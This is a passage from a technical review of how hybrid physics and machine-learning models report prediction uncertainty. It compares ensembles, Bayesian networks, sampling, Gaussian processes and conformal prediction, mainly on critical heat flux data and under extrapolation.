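Furlong and colleagues used 200 draws for each prediction. Their Bayesian network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, so its intervals include noise, unlike their ensemble's intervals. This means the widths of the two are not directly comparable.

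The usual simple family treats all weights as independent normal variables. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) warns that this neglects correlations that probably exist. In a hybrid model, the correlation between θ and the weights describes how they can compensate for each other.

For the simple machine, suppose w has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, β has a flat prior, and the fit uses the 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4. Their least-squares estimate was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The exact posterior standard deviation of β is √(0.05² + 0.012²) = 0.051, which gives a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.67. The best approximation that treats β and w as independent gives β the standard deviation it would have if w were known, which is 0.012. Its interval, from 0.55 to 0.59, is as narrow as that of a fit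 without any discrepancy and misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions are affected much less, because the standard deviation of the sum β + w is 0.017 instead of the correct 0.012.

Variational inference also tends to concentrate around one set of weights when several very different sets fit the data (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that takes less computation, switches off random units in a trained network during prediction and uses the spread of repeated predictions to estimate uncertainty.

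### Sampling θ and the weights together

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the simple family. It draws pairs of θ and w from the posterior itself:

1. Start from some θ and w, and calculate how probable they are given the data and the prior.
2. Propose a random change to both and run the hybrid model again.
3. Accept the change if it makes the pair more probable. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old.
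4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps, and make a prediction with each remaining pair.

In the long run, the pairs follow the posterior, including the correlation between θ and w. For the simple machine, this would give the correct 0.051. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo speeds up the search by using the posterior's slope to propose larger changes that are still likely to be accepted.

In Schmid and colleagues' tests, Markov chain Monte Carlo took five to seven days to draw about 10,000 samples on 20 processor cores, and the chains neither mixed well nor converged properly. Training 10,000 candidate ensemble members took 4 to 12 hours, also on 20 cores, and variational inference took less than a day on one core.

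Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) starts with variational inference and finds that many weights contribute little to the prediction uncertainty. Combining variational inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes sampling feasible for networks with up to hundreds of thousands of weights. *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* (2025) uses full Bayesian inference only for θ and optimizes the network's weights, so each update of θ treats the current weights as fixed. In the simple machine, holding w fixed would again reduce the standard deviation of β to 0.012.

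Sampling can include further errors if the analyst adds them as unknowns. *Posterior-Guided Adaptive Surrogate Refinement for Efficient Bayesian Calibration* (2026), on transient nuclear energy systems, estimates a bias in the heater power along with three physical parameters. It also widens the intervals by adding a model-discrepancy variance, scaled by an unknown factor, to the measurement variance. But if the calculation treats the discrepancy as independent from one reading to the next, it assumes the error averages out like noise, and the interval for θ still shrinks towards a possibly wrong value as readings are added.

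Even thorough sampling covers only predictions that some θ and w can produce. Schmid and colleagues assume that model bias is zero, as they say analysts often do, but they warn that networks trained on small or medium-sized data sets typically have some bias.

### Gaussian and deep Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process gives its variance by formula. For the discrepancy at a new point x,

variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

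Here k(x, x) is the variance at x before any data, K contains the covariances between the measured points, and k* contains the covariances between the measured points and x. A prediction interval for a new reading must also include the noise variance σ².

Suppose the discrepancy has a prior standard deviation of 2 °C, and the engineer takes one reading with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The standard deviation of the discrepancy then falls to about 0.5 °C at the flow where the engineer took the reading. It is 1.75 °C at a flow where the correlation with that point is 0.5, and it returns to 2 °C at flows far from the reading.

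The formula for the interval's width does not include the measured temperature, so the width would be the same whether the reading was 0.1 or 6 °C from the simulator's prediction. Measured errors affect the width only through three settings (the assumed size of the discrepancy, its correlation length and the noise), which analysts usually estimate from all the data together. A standard Gaussian process applies the same settings at all flows, even if the discrepancy is flat at high flow and steep at low flow.

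Engineering designers have used Gaussian processes since the early 2000s, mostly to choose where to run a simulator next. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* that these designers have made little effort to check the final model's uncertainty estimates.

When θ is fixed in the simulator, the variance of the Gaussian process that corrects it leaves out the uncertainty in θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan's full method includes that uncertainty.

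A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another, which lets the smoothness vary with the conditions. The exact formula no longer applies, so programs usually approximate the result by variational inference. Furlong and colleagues took their standard deviations directly from a two-layer model. Including noise is optional in such models, so readers need to check whether a reported interval includes it.

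### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not model the causes of error at all. It measures how wrong the finished model is on data that played no part in building it:

1. Set aside n measurements at random.
2. Tune θ and train the correction on the rest.
3. Calculate the absolute error |z − ẑ| for each held-out measurement and sort the errors.
4. For a target of 95%, take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up.
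5. Use that error as the half-width of every prediction interval.

With 99 held-out errors, k = 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.4 °C, every interval is the prediction ± 1.4 °C. When a new prediction's error is ranked together with the 99 held-out errors, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest held-out error. With fewer than 19 held-out errors, the method cannot give a finite 95% interval.

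A new measurement will fall inside the interval with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, as it is when they are independent draws from the same conditions. This guarantee holds even if the simulator is biased and the network is badly trained. If all members of an ensemble are 2 °C too low, most of the held-out errors will be around 2 °C, and the interval will be wide enough to include them.

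The 95% coverage is an average over both possible held-out sets and new cases. Coverage varies from one held-out set of 99 cases to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

It is also an average over operating conditions, so it can hide poor coverage at low flow, for example. Haußmann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage at every operating point without further assumptions.

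Wu and colleagues describe a refinement that trains a second model to predict the size of the error, σ̂(x), and ranks the ratios |z − ẑ|/σ̂(x) instead. The interval is then wider where σ̂ is larger. This can make coverage more even across inputs if σ̂ is accurate, but still only the average coverage is guaranteed.

A change in the plant breaks exchangeability. After the tubes are cleaned, errors from the months before no longer represent the errors to come. Fouling also breaks exchangeability, but gradually, and splitting the data at random can hide the effect. If the engineer takes a reading every minute, most held-out readings were taken within minutes of a training reading, so the model's errors on them are smaller than its errors next month will be.

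The guarantee also fails if she uses the held-out readings to tune θ, decide when to stop training or choose between designs. It covers future readings, not true temperatures. If the thermometer always reads 1 °C high, the held-out readings are also 1 °C too high, so the model's errors on them don't reveal the bias.

### Methods and error sources compared

The table assumes an additive correction and, in the ensemble and Gaussian-process columns, a fixed θ. It also assumes that the first four methods have a noise term, which the squared-error shortcut lacks. "As noise" means the error can enlarge the estimated noise where there are training data. "If held out" means the interval includes the error as far as it affects the held-out cases.

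| Source of error | Deep ensemble | Variational network | Sampling θ and weights | Gaussian process | Split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator parameters | no | only if θ has a distribution, often too narrow | yes, given the priors | no | if held out |
| Random training choices | yes | no | does not arise if the chains converge | does not arise | if held out |
| Limited training data | mostly no | partly | yes, given the priors | yes, given the covariance function | if held out |
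| Form of the correction | as noise | as noise | as noise | as noise | if held out |
| Sensor noise | yes | yes | yes | yes | if held out |
| Sensor bias | no | no | only if added as an unknown | no | no |
| Uncertain inputs | as noise | as noise | as noise or as added unknowns | as noise | if held out |
| Numerical error | as noise | as noise | as noise | as noise | if held out |
| Later change in the plant | no | no | no | no | no |

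## How accurate are the intervals within the range of the training data?

A learned correction should be most reliable within the range of its training data, so this is the easiest test for a hybrid model's intervals. The critical heat flux study by Furlong and colleagues is unusually useful because it compares several interval methods using the same measurements.

### Nine models and two training sets

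The study concerns dryout, in which the film of water on a heated tube disappears and the metal overheats. Furlong and colleagues used two established formulas from earlier tube experiments, the Biasi and Bowring correlations, as base models. On the study's data, the mean error is 6.9% of the measured heat flux for Biasi and 6.8% for Bowring, and the worst errors are 172% and 626%, respectively.

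Each hybrid adds a learned correction to one of the correlations. The correction's inputs are the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the mass flux and how far the incoming water is below boiling. A "pure" version predicts the heat flux without a base model. Intervals for each of the three versions come from three methods: an ensemble of 20 networks, a Bayesian neural network and a deep Gaussian process.

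Furlong and colleagues trained all nine models on 7,350 measurements, then again on only 9, and tested them on the same 920 or so held-out measurements. Even in the second case, more data was available than those 9 measurements, because the correlations already summarize many experiments and another 920 or so measurements could be used to tune the design of the networks.

### Reading a calibration curve

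To check the intervals, divide each test error by the standard deviation the model reported for it:

u = (measured − predicted) / reported standard deviation

If the reported values are right and the errors are normal, 50% of the u values fall below 0, 84% below 1 and 97.5% below 1.96. A calibration curve plots the observed shares against these expected shares, so perfect intervals give a diagonal line. If the model is overconfident, too many u values lie far from zero, and the curve runs above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident model, whose intervals are wider than necessary, gives the opposite pattern. A systematic error in one direction shifts the whole curve to one side of the diagonal.

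The miscalibration area is the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is hard to interpret without a scale. If the errors are normal, centred on zero and r times as large as reported, the area works out as

area = |1/4 − arctan(1/r)/π|

With r = 2, the area is 0.10 and a 95% interval contains only 67% of the measurements. The area can't exceed 0.25 unless the predictions are also biased, so an area that looks small can still mean poor coverage.

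### Ensembles

The table gives the reported spread as a percentage of the predicted value.

| Version | Training points | Mean error | Mean reported spread | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure network | 7,350 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.068 |
| Biasi hybrid | 7,350 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.077 |
| Bowring hybrid | 7,350 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.082 |
| Pure network | 9 | 35.4% | 23.5% | 0.113 |
| Biasi hybrid | 9 | 6.1% | 1.9% | 0.188 |
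| Bowring hybrid | 9 | 6.4% | 2.7% | 0.135 |

With plentiful data, all three versions are accurate, and Furlong and colleagues consider them well calibrated, which seems generous. They don't report coverage, but by the formula above, areas of 0.068 to 0.082 correspond to errors about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as reported. The 95% intervals would then contain only 75 to 79% of the measurements. The averages in the table also suggest that the reported errors are too small, since a correct spread of 1.3% would go with a mean error of about 1.0%.

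A likely cause is that the spread of these ensembles leaves out noise. In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the same database without a base model. They judged the uncertainty in its weights to be negligible compared with the scatter in the data.

With nine points, the hybrids are almost six times as accurate as the pure network. But the Biasi hybrid's error more than tripled, while its spread grew only from 1.3% to 1.9%. Its errors are four to five times as large as reported, so a 95% interval would contain only 30 to 40% of the measurements. The Bowring hybrid's interval would contain about half of them.

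Noise explains little of the gap between the spread and the error. With 7,350 points, the Biasi hybrid's typical (root-mean-square) error was 2.8%, so the random noise can hardly be larger than that. Adding 2.8% of noise to the spread with nine points would give 3.4%, but the typical error with nine points was 8.8%.

Furlong and colleagues describe the pure network as underconfident with nine points, because its calibration curve lies entirely above the diagonal. I doubt this, because if its reported spread of 23.5% were correct, its mean error would be about 19%, but it was 35%. Biased predictions also produce a curve that stays on one side of the diagonal. Still, the network's large errors came with a large reported uncertainty, which would warn an engineer not to use it.

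### Bayesian networks and deep Gaussian processes

| Model | Error, 7,350 points | Spread | Area | Error, 9 points | Spread | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, pure | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.051 | 89.6% | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Bayesian, Biasi | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.023 | 9.6% | 12.1% | 0.167 |
| Bayesian, Bowring | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.012 | 6.5% | 15.5% | 0.102 |
| Deep Gaussian process, pure | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.174 | 62.9% | 9.8% | 0.209 |
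| Deep Gaussian process, Biasi | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.156 | 11.1% | 8.8% | 0.112 |
| Deep Gaussian process, Bowring | 5.2% | 3.6% | 0.106 | 10.3% | 7.4% | 0.094 |

(These are the preprint's figures. The abstract of the journal version by Furlong and colleagues gives errors of 2.14% for the Bayesian hybrids and over 6% for the deep Gaussian processes.)

With 7,350 points, the Bayesian hybrids have the best intervals in the study. Their areas correspond to about 96 to 98% coverage for a 95% interval. Their spreads are three times those of the ensembles, at least partly because they include noise.

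Furlong and colleagues nevertheless favour the Biasi ensemble for use in a reactor code, citing its low error and small uncertainties. (*Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, from 2025, covers that use.) The low error is an advantage, but small reported uncertainties help only if they are correct. The Bayesian hybrids seem the better choice for setting a safety margin, unless someone adds a noise term to the ensemble and tests it again.

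Furlong and colleagues describe all three Bayesian versions as underconfident with nine points. This fits the Bowring hybrid, whose errors were about half as large as its reported uncertainty. But the Biasi hybrid's spread matches its average error quite well, so its large area may come mostly from the bias that Furlong and colleagues noticed at low heat fluxes. Its correction also raised the mean error to 9.6%, from 6.9% for the Biasi correlation alone. The pure Bayesian network was useless because it predicted about 2,250 kW/m² whatever the conditions.

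The deep Gaussian processes were overconfident in all six cases. The pure version was the worst, with a mean error of 63% and a reported spread of 10%. Models other than hybrids can therefore be overconfident when data are scarce, and hybrids are not always overconfident. The interval method affects overconfidence as much as the base model does. All the models trained on nine points used the same nine measurements, and a different set might change the ranking.

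### How a good base model can hide uncertainty

The Biasi ensemble reported little uncertainty after training on only nine measurements, plausibly because its 20 members share most of their error, and shared error doesn't show in the spread of their predictions. Furlong and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Suppose the true heat flux is 2,000 kW/m². The Biasi correlation is off by about 140 kW/m² on average, and the nine-point correction reduces this only to about 120. Most of the error therefore still comes from the correlation. The 20 corrections are small and differ from one another by only about 40 kW/m². A pure network has to learn the whole heat flux from the nine points, so its members' predictions can differ much more.

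On this account, a good base model lowers the error because it is nearly right, and lowers the apparent uncertainty because every member uses it. The second effect would occur even with a bad base model. One test would be to build half the members on Biasi and half on Bowring. If the shared correlation is the cause of the low apparent uncertainty, the spread among members should grow much more than the error.

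### Other hybrids

In 2024, Schmid and colleagues compared ensembles, variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo for networks inside differential equations. They used artificial data, so they knew the true answers. Their ten scenarios came from two epidemic models and a system with quadratic equations, with different kinds and amounts of noise. In the epidemic models, people pass from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered, and a network supplies the changing transmission rate. The training data were 30 noisy measurements over time of only the infected and recovered groups.

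In the epidemic example shown in most detail, all three methods described the measured groups reasonably well but differed on the two groups without measurements. Variational inference gave the unmeasured groups bands as narrow as those for the measured groups, and these bands missed the true curves. The ensemble's bands were appropriately wider for the unmeasured groups. Markov chain Monte Carlo gave narrower bands than the ensemble, and only its predictions fitted a new outbreak with different starting numbers.

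Schmid and colleagues judge the methods mainly from plots, so their results don't give a coverage rate. The results do suggest that good intervals for a measured outlet temperature are only weak evidence of good intervals for an unmeasured tube-wall temperature, even in the same model.

A newer comparison puts numbers on the intervals. Venkataramanan, Vemuri and Denzler (2026), in *APIC*, used three artificial systems whose simulators lack a physical effect, such as the damping of a spring. They scored each method by the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over several confidence levels:

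| Method | Damped spring | Predators and prey | Drifting, spreading substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's Gaussian process | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Physics-informed network with a correction network, in an ensemble | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Their own method (latent version) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

These gaps are large, but the score doesn't show whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow. For the spring, the Gaussian process had an average error of only 0.017, while its likelihood score suggests a reported standard deviation near 0.2, so its intervals were probably much too wide. The comparison also favours the new method because it learns from many related systems before it sees the test system, while the other two methods start with only a few measurements of one system.

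Intervals can also be accurate for the correction but not for the final prediction. In *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification*, Buchanan, Eidi and Dwight (2026) corrected a fast airflow simulator that represents turbulence crudely. They used a much more detailed simulation of air flowing over a hill to calculate the corrections the fast simulator needed, then trained Bayesian neural networks to predict them.

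On the same flow, intervals of one standard deviation, which should contain 68% of the values, contained about 75% of the needed corrections. Without the noise term, they contained only 37 to 43%. But after the corrections passed through the simulator, the intervals contained 14% of the detailed simulation's values for turbulent energy and 5% for air speed.

Part of the reason is that even the exact corrections don't make the fast simulator match the detailed one. Buchanan and colleagues call the remaining error the "correction ceiling", and their intervals have no term for it. The intervals did much better when compared with the fast simulator's output under the exact corrections, containing 57% of the turbulent-energy values and 69% of the speeds. This was the training flow, so neither a lack of data nor unfamiliar conditions can explain the 14% and 5%. Engineers should therefore test the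 intervals on the quantity they care about, as well as on the correction.

### What a random split can show

Furlong and colleagues shuffled their measurements before dividing them into training, validation and test sets. The measurements come from a public database, which Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*. It pools data from 59 sources, collected over 60 years. A random split of such data usually puts measurements from the same laboratory, and often the same tube, in both the training and test sets.

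This matters if each experiment has its own systematic error. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) warn in the benchmark's specification, *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, that measurement uncertainties in these experiments can be significant. The tube's diameter and length often identify the experiment a measurement came from, so a network that receives them can learn that experiment's bias along with the physics.

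Suppose the biases of different experiments have a standard deviation of 5%, and readings within an experiment scatter by 2%. A network that has learned every bias will have errors of about 2% on a random test set, and a 95% interval of ±3.9% will look correct. In a new experiment, the unknown bias and the scatter together have a standard deviation of 5.4%, so the same interval would contain about 53% of the readings.

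A random split therefore tests predictions for further readings from known experiments. To test predictions for a new experiment, engineers have to hold out whole experiments, preferably several in turn. Cazzola and colleagues instead stratify their random split by source, which spreads each experiment over the training and test sets. They do this to cope with differences in instruments and technology over the decades, but a new experiment would also bring such differences.

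The benchmark offers a better test of accuracy. Its organizers withheld 560 measurements from four other datasets, of which about 310 lie within the range of the public database. On the public data, the best of the 48 submitted models had errors three to five times lower than a standard look-up table. On the new measurements within range, errors were still two to three times lower. This is good evidence that machine-learning models can predict new experiments within range, but this phase of the benchmark did not test intervals.

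The training data can also have gaps within its range. For example, a pressure and a tube diameter can each be common in the data without ever occurring together. Le Corre and colleagues found that the models disagreed strongly in such gaps.

### Recalibration with few measurements

Engineers can use held-out data to widen intervals that are too narrow. A simple method multiplies every reported standard deviation by the root-mean-square of the held-out u values, so if the errors are typically four times as large as reported, the intervals become four times as wide. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) applies this kind of scaling to surrogates for engineering simulations, with a separate factor for each output. Fitting the factors required 100 held-out shapes. Without the factors, the spreads from sampling methods would have given intervals that were much too narrow.

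Conformal prediction also works well when there are enough measurements. Cazzola and colleagues set aside 300 measurements and aimed for 95% coverage. Intervals of constant width contained 93.1% of the test measurements, and intervals that adapted to the conditions contained 96.9%. With 300 held-out measurements, chance alone could explain both deviations. Because the data were split at random, this result also applies only to further readings from known experiments.

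Scarce data are a harder problem because the same measurements are needed both to train the correction and to set the interval. With n independent, normally distributed errors, the standard error of the scaling factor is about 1/√(2n) of its value, which is 7% for 100 held-out measurements and 35% for four. A single factor also can't fix a spread that is small where the errors are large.

Conformal prediction with n held-out errors can guarantee coverage of at most n/(n + 1) with a finite interval. An engineer who has nine measurements, trains on five and holds out four can therefore guarantee at most 80%. Furlong and colleagues' roughly 920 validation measurements would be ample for recalibration, but an engineer with that many would train on more than nine.

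The engineer could instead leave the Biasi correlation uncorrected and use all nine measurements to set the interval, with the largest error as its half-width. This guarantees 90% coverage on average if future cases are exchangeable with the nine, although the coverage from any particular set of nine would vary by about 9 percentage points. She would lose little accuracy, because the nine-point ensemble correction only reduced the mean error from 6.9% to 6.1%.

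## What happens outside the range of the training data?

Suppose a pump fails and the refinery has to run its heat exchanger at a water flow of 1 kg/s, when the lowest flow in the training data was 2 kg/s. The hybrid model still returns a temperature, but no measurement shows how large the correction should be at that flow. The amount the model adds there depends mostly on the type of correction.

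### How each type of correction continues

The simulator's errors in the earlier training example were 4.0, 2.0, 0.1 and −0.1 °C at flows of 2, 4, 6 and 8 kg/s. Three corrections that fit these errors about equally well disagree at 1 kg/s:

| Correction | Added at 2 kg/s | Added at 1 kg/s | General behaviour beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean Gaussian process, correlation length 1 kg/s | 4.0 °C | 2.3 °C | fades to zero |
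| One-unit network, max(0, 6 − q) | 4.0 °C | 5.0 °C | continues in a straight line |
| Decision tree with a separate value for each reading | 4.0 °C | 4.0 °C | stays constant |

The Gaussian process correction fades far from the data because the correlation between the new flow and the measured flows falls towards zero. As O'Hagan puts it, the prediction there just uses the tuned simulator. With a longer correlation length, the correction reaches further beyond the data but still fades.

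The unit in the second row is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and beyond the last bend it follows a single line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. Such a network can extrapolate a straight trend well, but not a curved one.

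Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that leaves this range with a slope of 6 predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs. The third network, which used a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU, stayed closest to the curve up to x = 6, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. All three had fitted the training range almost exactly, so these differences could not be seen from the fit there.

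*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that large networks' predictions often drift instead towards a constant as the inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing any inputs. Rocha and colleagues expect this drift in networks with many inputs or with layers that normalize the signal, but expect small regression networks without such layers to diverge. For a correction trained on squared error, the best constant is the simulator's average error in the training data. In the refinery example, the hybrid would then add this average, 1.5 °C, even at very high flow, where the simulator needs no correction.

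### When returning to the base model is safe

Returning to the base model is safe if somebody has tested that model under the new conditions, or if there is a physical reason for the discrepancy to vanish there. At a flow of 12 kg/s all the tubes get plenty of water, so the refinery's simulator should be nearly right without a correction. At 1 kg/s the water is probably spread even less evenly than at 2 kg/s, so the simulator's error grows while the Gaussian process's correction shrinks. If the simulator's error were 5 °C, the hybrid would still be off by 2.7 °C.

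When the simulator falls back on its base model, its predictions also depend on the value of θ. For the simple machine, tuning to efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave β = 0.566. At an effort of 6, the tuned simulator predicts 3.40 units of work, while the real machine delivers 3.00. Using the true efficiency, 0.65, without a discrepancy term gives a worse prediction, 3.90, because the tuned value had absorbed some of the friction. Li and Xiong credit accurate parameters for their method's good predictions at untested mirror temperatures, but an accurate parameter isn't enough when the missing effect keeps growing.

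### A confident forecast of the wrong peak

O'Hagan's object in a hot medium shows how misleading an interval can become when the model has no discrepancy term at all. Tuned to 91 observations from each of three periods, the simulator θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t) gave these forecasts of the peak, which is really 12.17:

| Period observed | Predicted peak | Standard deviation | Error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
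| 0.1 to 1 | 19.42 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 14.75 | 0.38 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 4.0 |

With the earliest data, the 95% interval runs from about 16.4 to 22.5 and lies entirely above the true peak. These observations contain little information about cooling, since by time 1 the real temperature is only 13% below what steady heating would have produced. The simulator's cooling process has to be tuned using only this slight bend in the temperature curve. The simulator's exponential curve bends from the start, whereas the real curve is almost straight at first and then bends faster, so the simulator underestimates later cooling.

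Observing until time 2 cut the forecast's error from 7.3 to 2.6, but made its interval worse because the standard deviation shrank by a larger factor.

Adding a simple Gaussian-process discrepancy widens extrapolated intervals, but O'Hagan warns that they may still be too narrow. For the simple machine, suppose the posterior for β has a mean of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the discrepancy has returned to its prior, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3.

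| Effort | Prediction | 95% interval | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.40 | 2.6 to 4.2 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 5.66 | 4.5 to 6.8 | 4.33 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 9.3 to 13.4 | 6.50 |

The interval widens as effort increases, but the error grows faster because this Gaussian process assumes that the discrepancy is about the same size everywhere, while friction takes a growing share of the work. O'Hagan therefore wants good prior knowledge of the discrepancy both inside and outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

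Some intervals get narrower farther from the data. *Inference at the data's edge* (2024) describes this problem for methods that assume the fitted model is correct. If the fitted curve returns to the mean, the calculated uncertainty about distant outcomes keeps falling, and the interval collapses around the mean. An ensemble of corrections that all fade to zero would have the same problem.

### Twelve interval methods beyond their data

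The broadest recent test is *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), which compares 12 interval methods on seven engineering datasets. All the models are regression models without a simulator, so the results apply to hybrids only indirectly. A learned correction is also a regression model, but a good base model can leave it much less room for error.

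Lawal and colleagues first tested each method on a random split, then on progressively harder ones. In the hardest tests, five datasets required extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any training specimen or ships faster than any in the training data. The other two instead tested the methods under new conditions, one with a new kind of engine fault and the other with a sensor's first winter. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals for seven of the methods. Its last column gives the interval width as a share of the measured quantity's full range.

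| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction around a Gaussian process | 96% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 54% | 29% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 48% | 22% |
| NGBoost, a boosted-tree method | 88% | 40% | 15% |

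On the random split, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the test points on every dataset, consistent with their guarantee. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. On the five extrapolation datasets alone, their average coverage was 46%. No method was consistently best, though seven datasets may be too few to detect a moderate difference between them.

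Lawal and colleagues trace the failures to three mechanisms. The first is that tree models' predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data. In one dataset, the models were trained on the heating loads of buildings with glazing ratios of at most 25%, then tested on buildings with a ratio of 40%. The average heating load at 40% was 25.4 kWh/m², but two tree-based methods still predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. The prediction intervals of the tree-based methods contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time. Conformal calibration couldn't correct this because it set the width of the intervals using data from the range where the trees were still accurate.

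Gaussian processes failed in another way. They cover more points by widening their intervals, by an amount that depends on the chosen correlation function. On the ship-turbine data, the default function covered every point, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the target, too wide to be useful. Choosing the function by validation on the training side reduced coverage to 80% on that data but raised it from 8% to 48% on the building data. Across all the tuned methods, improvement on the training side was almost uncorrelated with improvement under hard shift (rank correlation 0.04).

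Of the three methods, the deep ensemble failed in the most useful way. Its intervals were too narrow overall, but they were generally wider where its errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65), so a scaling factor fitted to new measurements could help. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to the old data would also help.

### A method that can decline to give an interval

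The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, compares the new conditions with the old ones. It gives each held-out case a weight

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the old data

so errors under conditions like the new ones count for more. The new case also gets a weight. If that weight is more than 5% of the total, no finite 95% interval is possible, and the method returns an infinite one. Statisticians call this abstaining. With 99 held-out cases of weight 1, it happens as soon as the new case's weight exceeds about 5.2.

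If the density ratio between new and old inputs is known, the guarantee still holds when the frequency of different conditions changes. A classifier can estimate this ratio by learning to distinguish new inputs from old ones, without any new measurements of the output. The guarantee does not hold under true extrapolation, where the old density is zero.

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of the test points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Most of the finite intervals it returned were sound, but on the concrete data it gave intervals for only 3% of the points, and these covered only 67% of the measurements at those points.

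The power plant data are hourly records from a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second one. Lawal and colleagues trained on the coolest 75% of hours and predicted the electrical output in the hottest 25%. The change was mild, and the median prediction error of the other methods grew only 1.4-fold. Weighted conformal prediction still abstained on 95% of the hot hours, so an operator planning for a heatwave would have had a usable interval for one hour in twenty. In the remaining hours, about 100 in each run, its intervals contained the true output 93% of the time.

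### Does the physics help?

Engineers often choose hybrids because they expect physics to hold outside the data. Zhao, Shirvan and colleagues gave an early and apparently influential demonstration in *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019). They studied the form of critical heat flux in which vapour blankets the heated surface. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, corrected either a standard look-up table or a physical model by Liu and colleagues. They trained the forest on tubes with a mass flux below a cutoff and tested it above the cutoff.

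| Typical relative error above the cutoff | Cutoff 5,000 kg/m²s | Cutoff 2,000 | Cutoff 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training measurements | 1,242 | 434 | 74 |
| Forest alone | 21% | 27% | 38% |
| Look-up table alone | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Table with forest correction | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| Liu model alone | 27% | 34% | 32% |
| Liu model with forest correction | 13% | 17% | 28% |

The hybrids clearly beat the forest on its own, but only their correction was extrapolating. Zhao and colleagues say both base models were within their valid range throughout, and most of the tube measurements had been used to build the look-up table. The experiment therefore supports using a base model that already works under the new conditions. It doesn't show what happens when the base model also leaves its valid range, and it reports no uncertainty intervals.

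Physics also helps only with the part of the problem it describes. In *A Physics-Chemistry-Informed Neural Network (PCINN) for Real-Time Spatial-ALD Coverage Prediction*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled a coating process in which a surface moves past a gas inlet. Known equations give the effect of exposure time, which depends on the surface's speed. A network supplies the gas concentration at the surface, which depends on a curtain of inert gas. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always predicting the average.

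At surface speeds outside the training range, the hybrid's R² averaged 0.90 over eight runs, while a plain network's ranged from −2.01 to 0.95. At curtain speeds outside the training range, both models failed, with an average R² of −7.9 for the hybrid and −7.8 for the plain network. The data came from a simulation with the same surface chemistry as the hybrid, which made the surface-speed test easier than a test on real plant data would be. The failure at new curtain speeds is more informative because it happened even though the hybrid's chemistry matched the simulation's.

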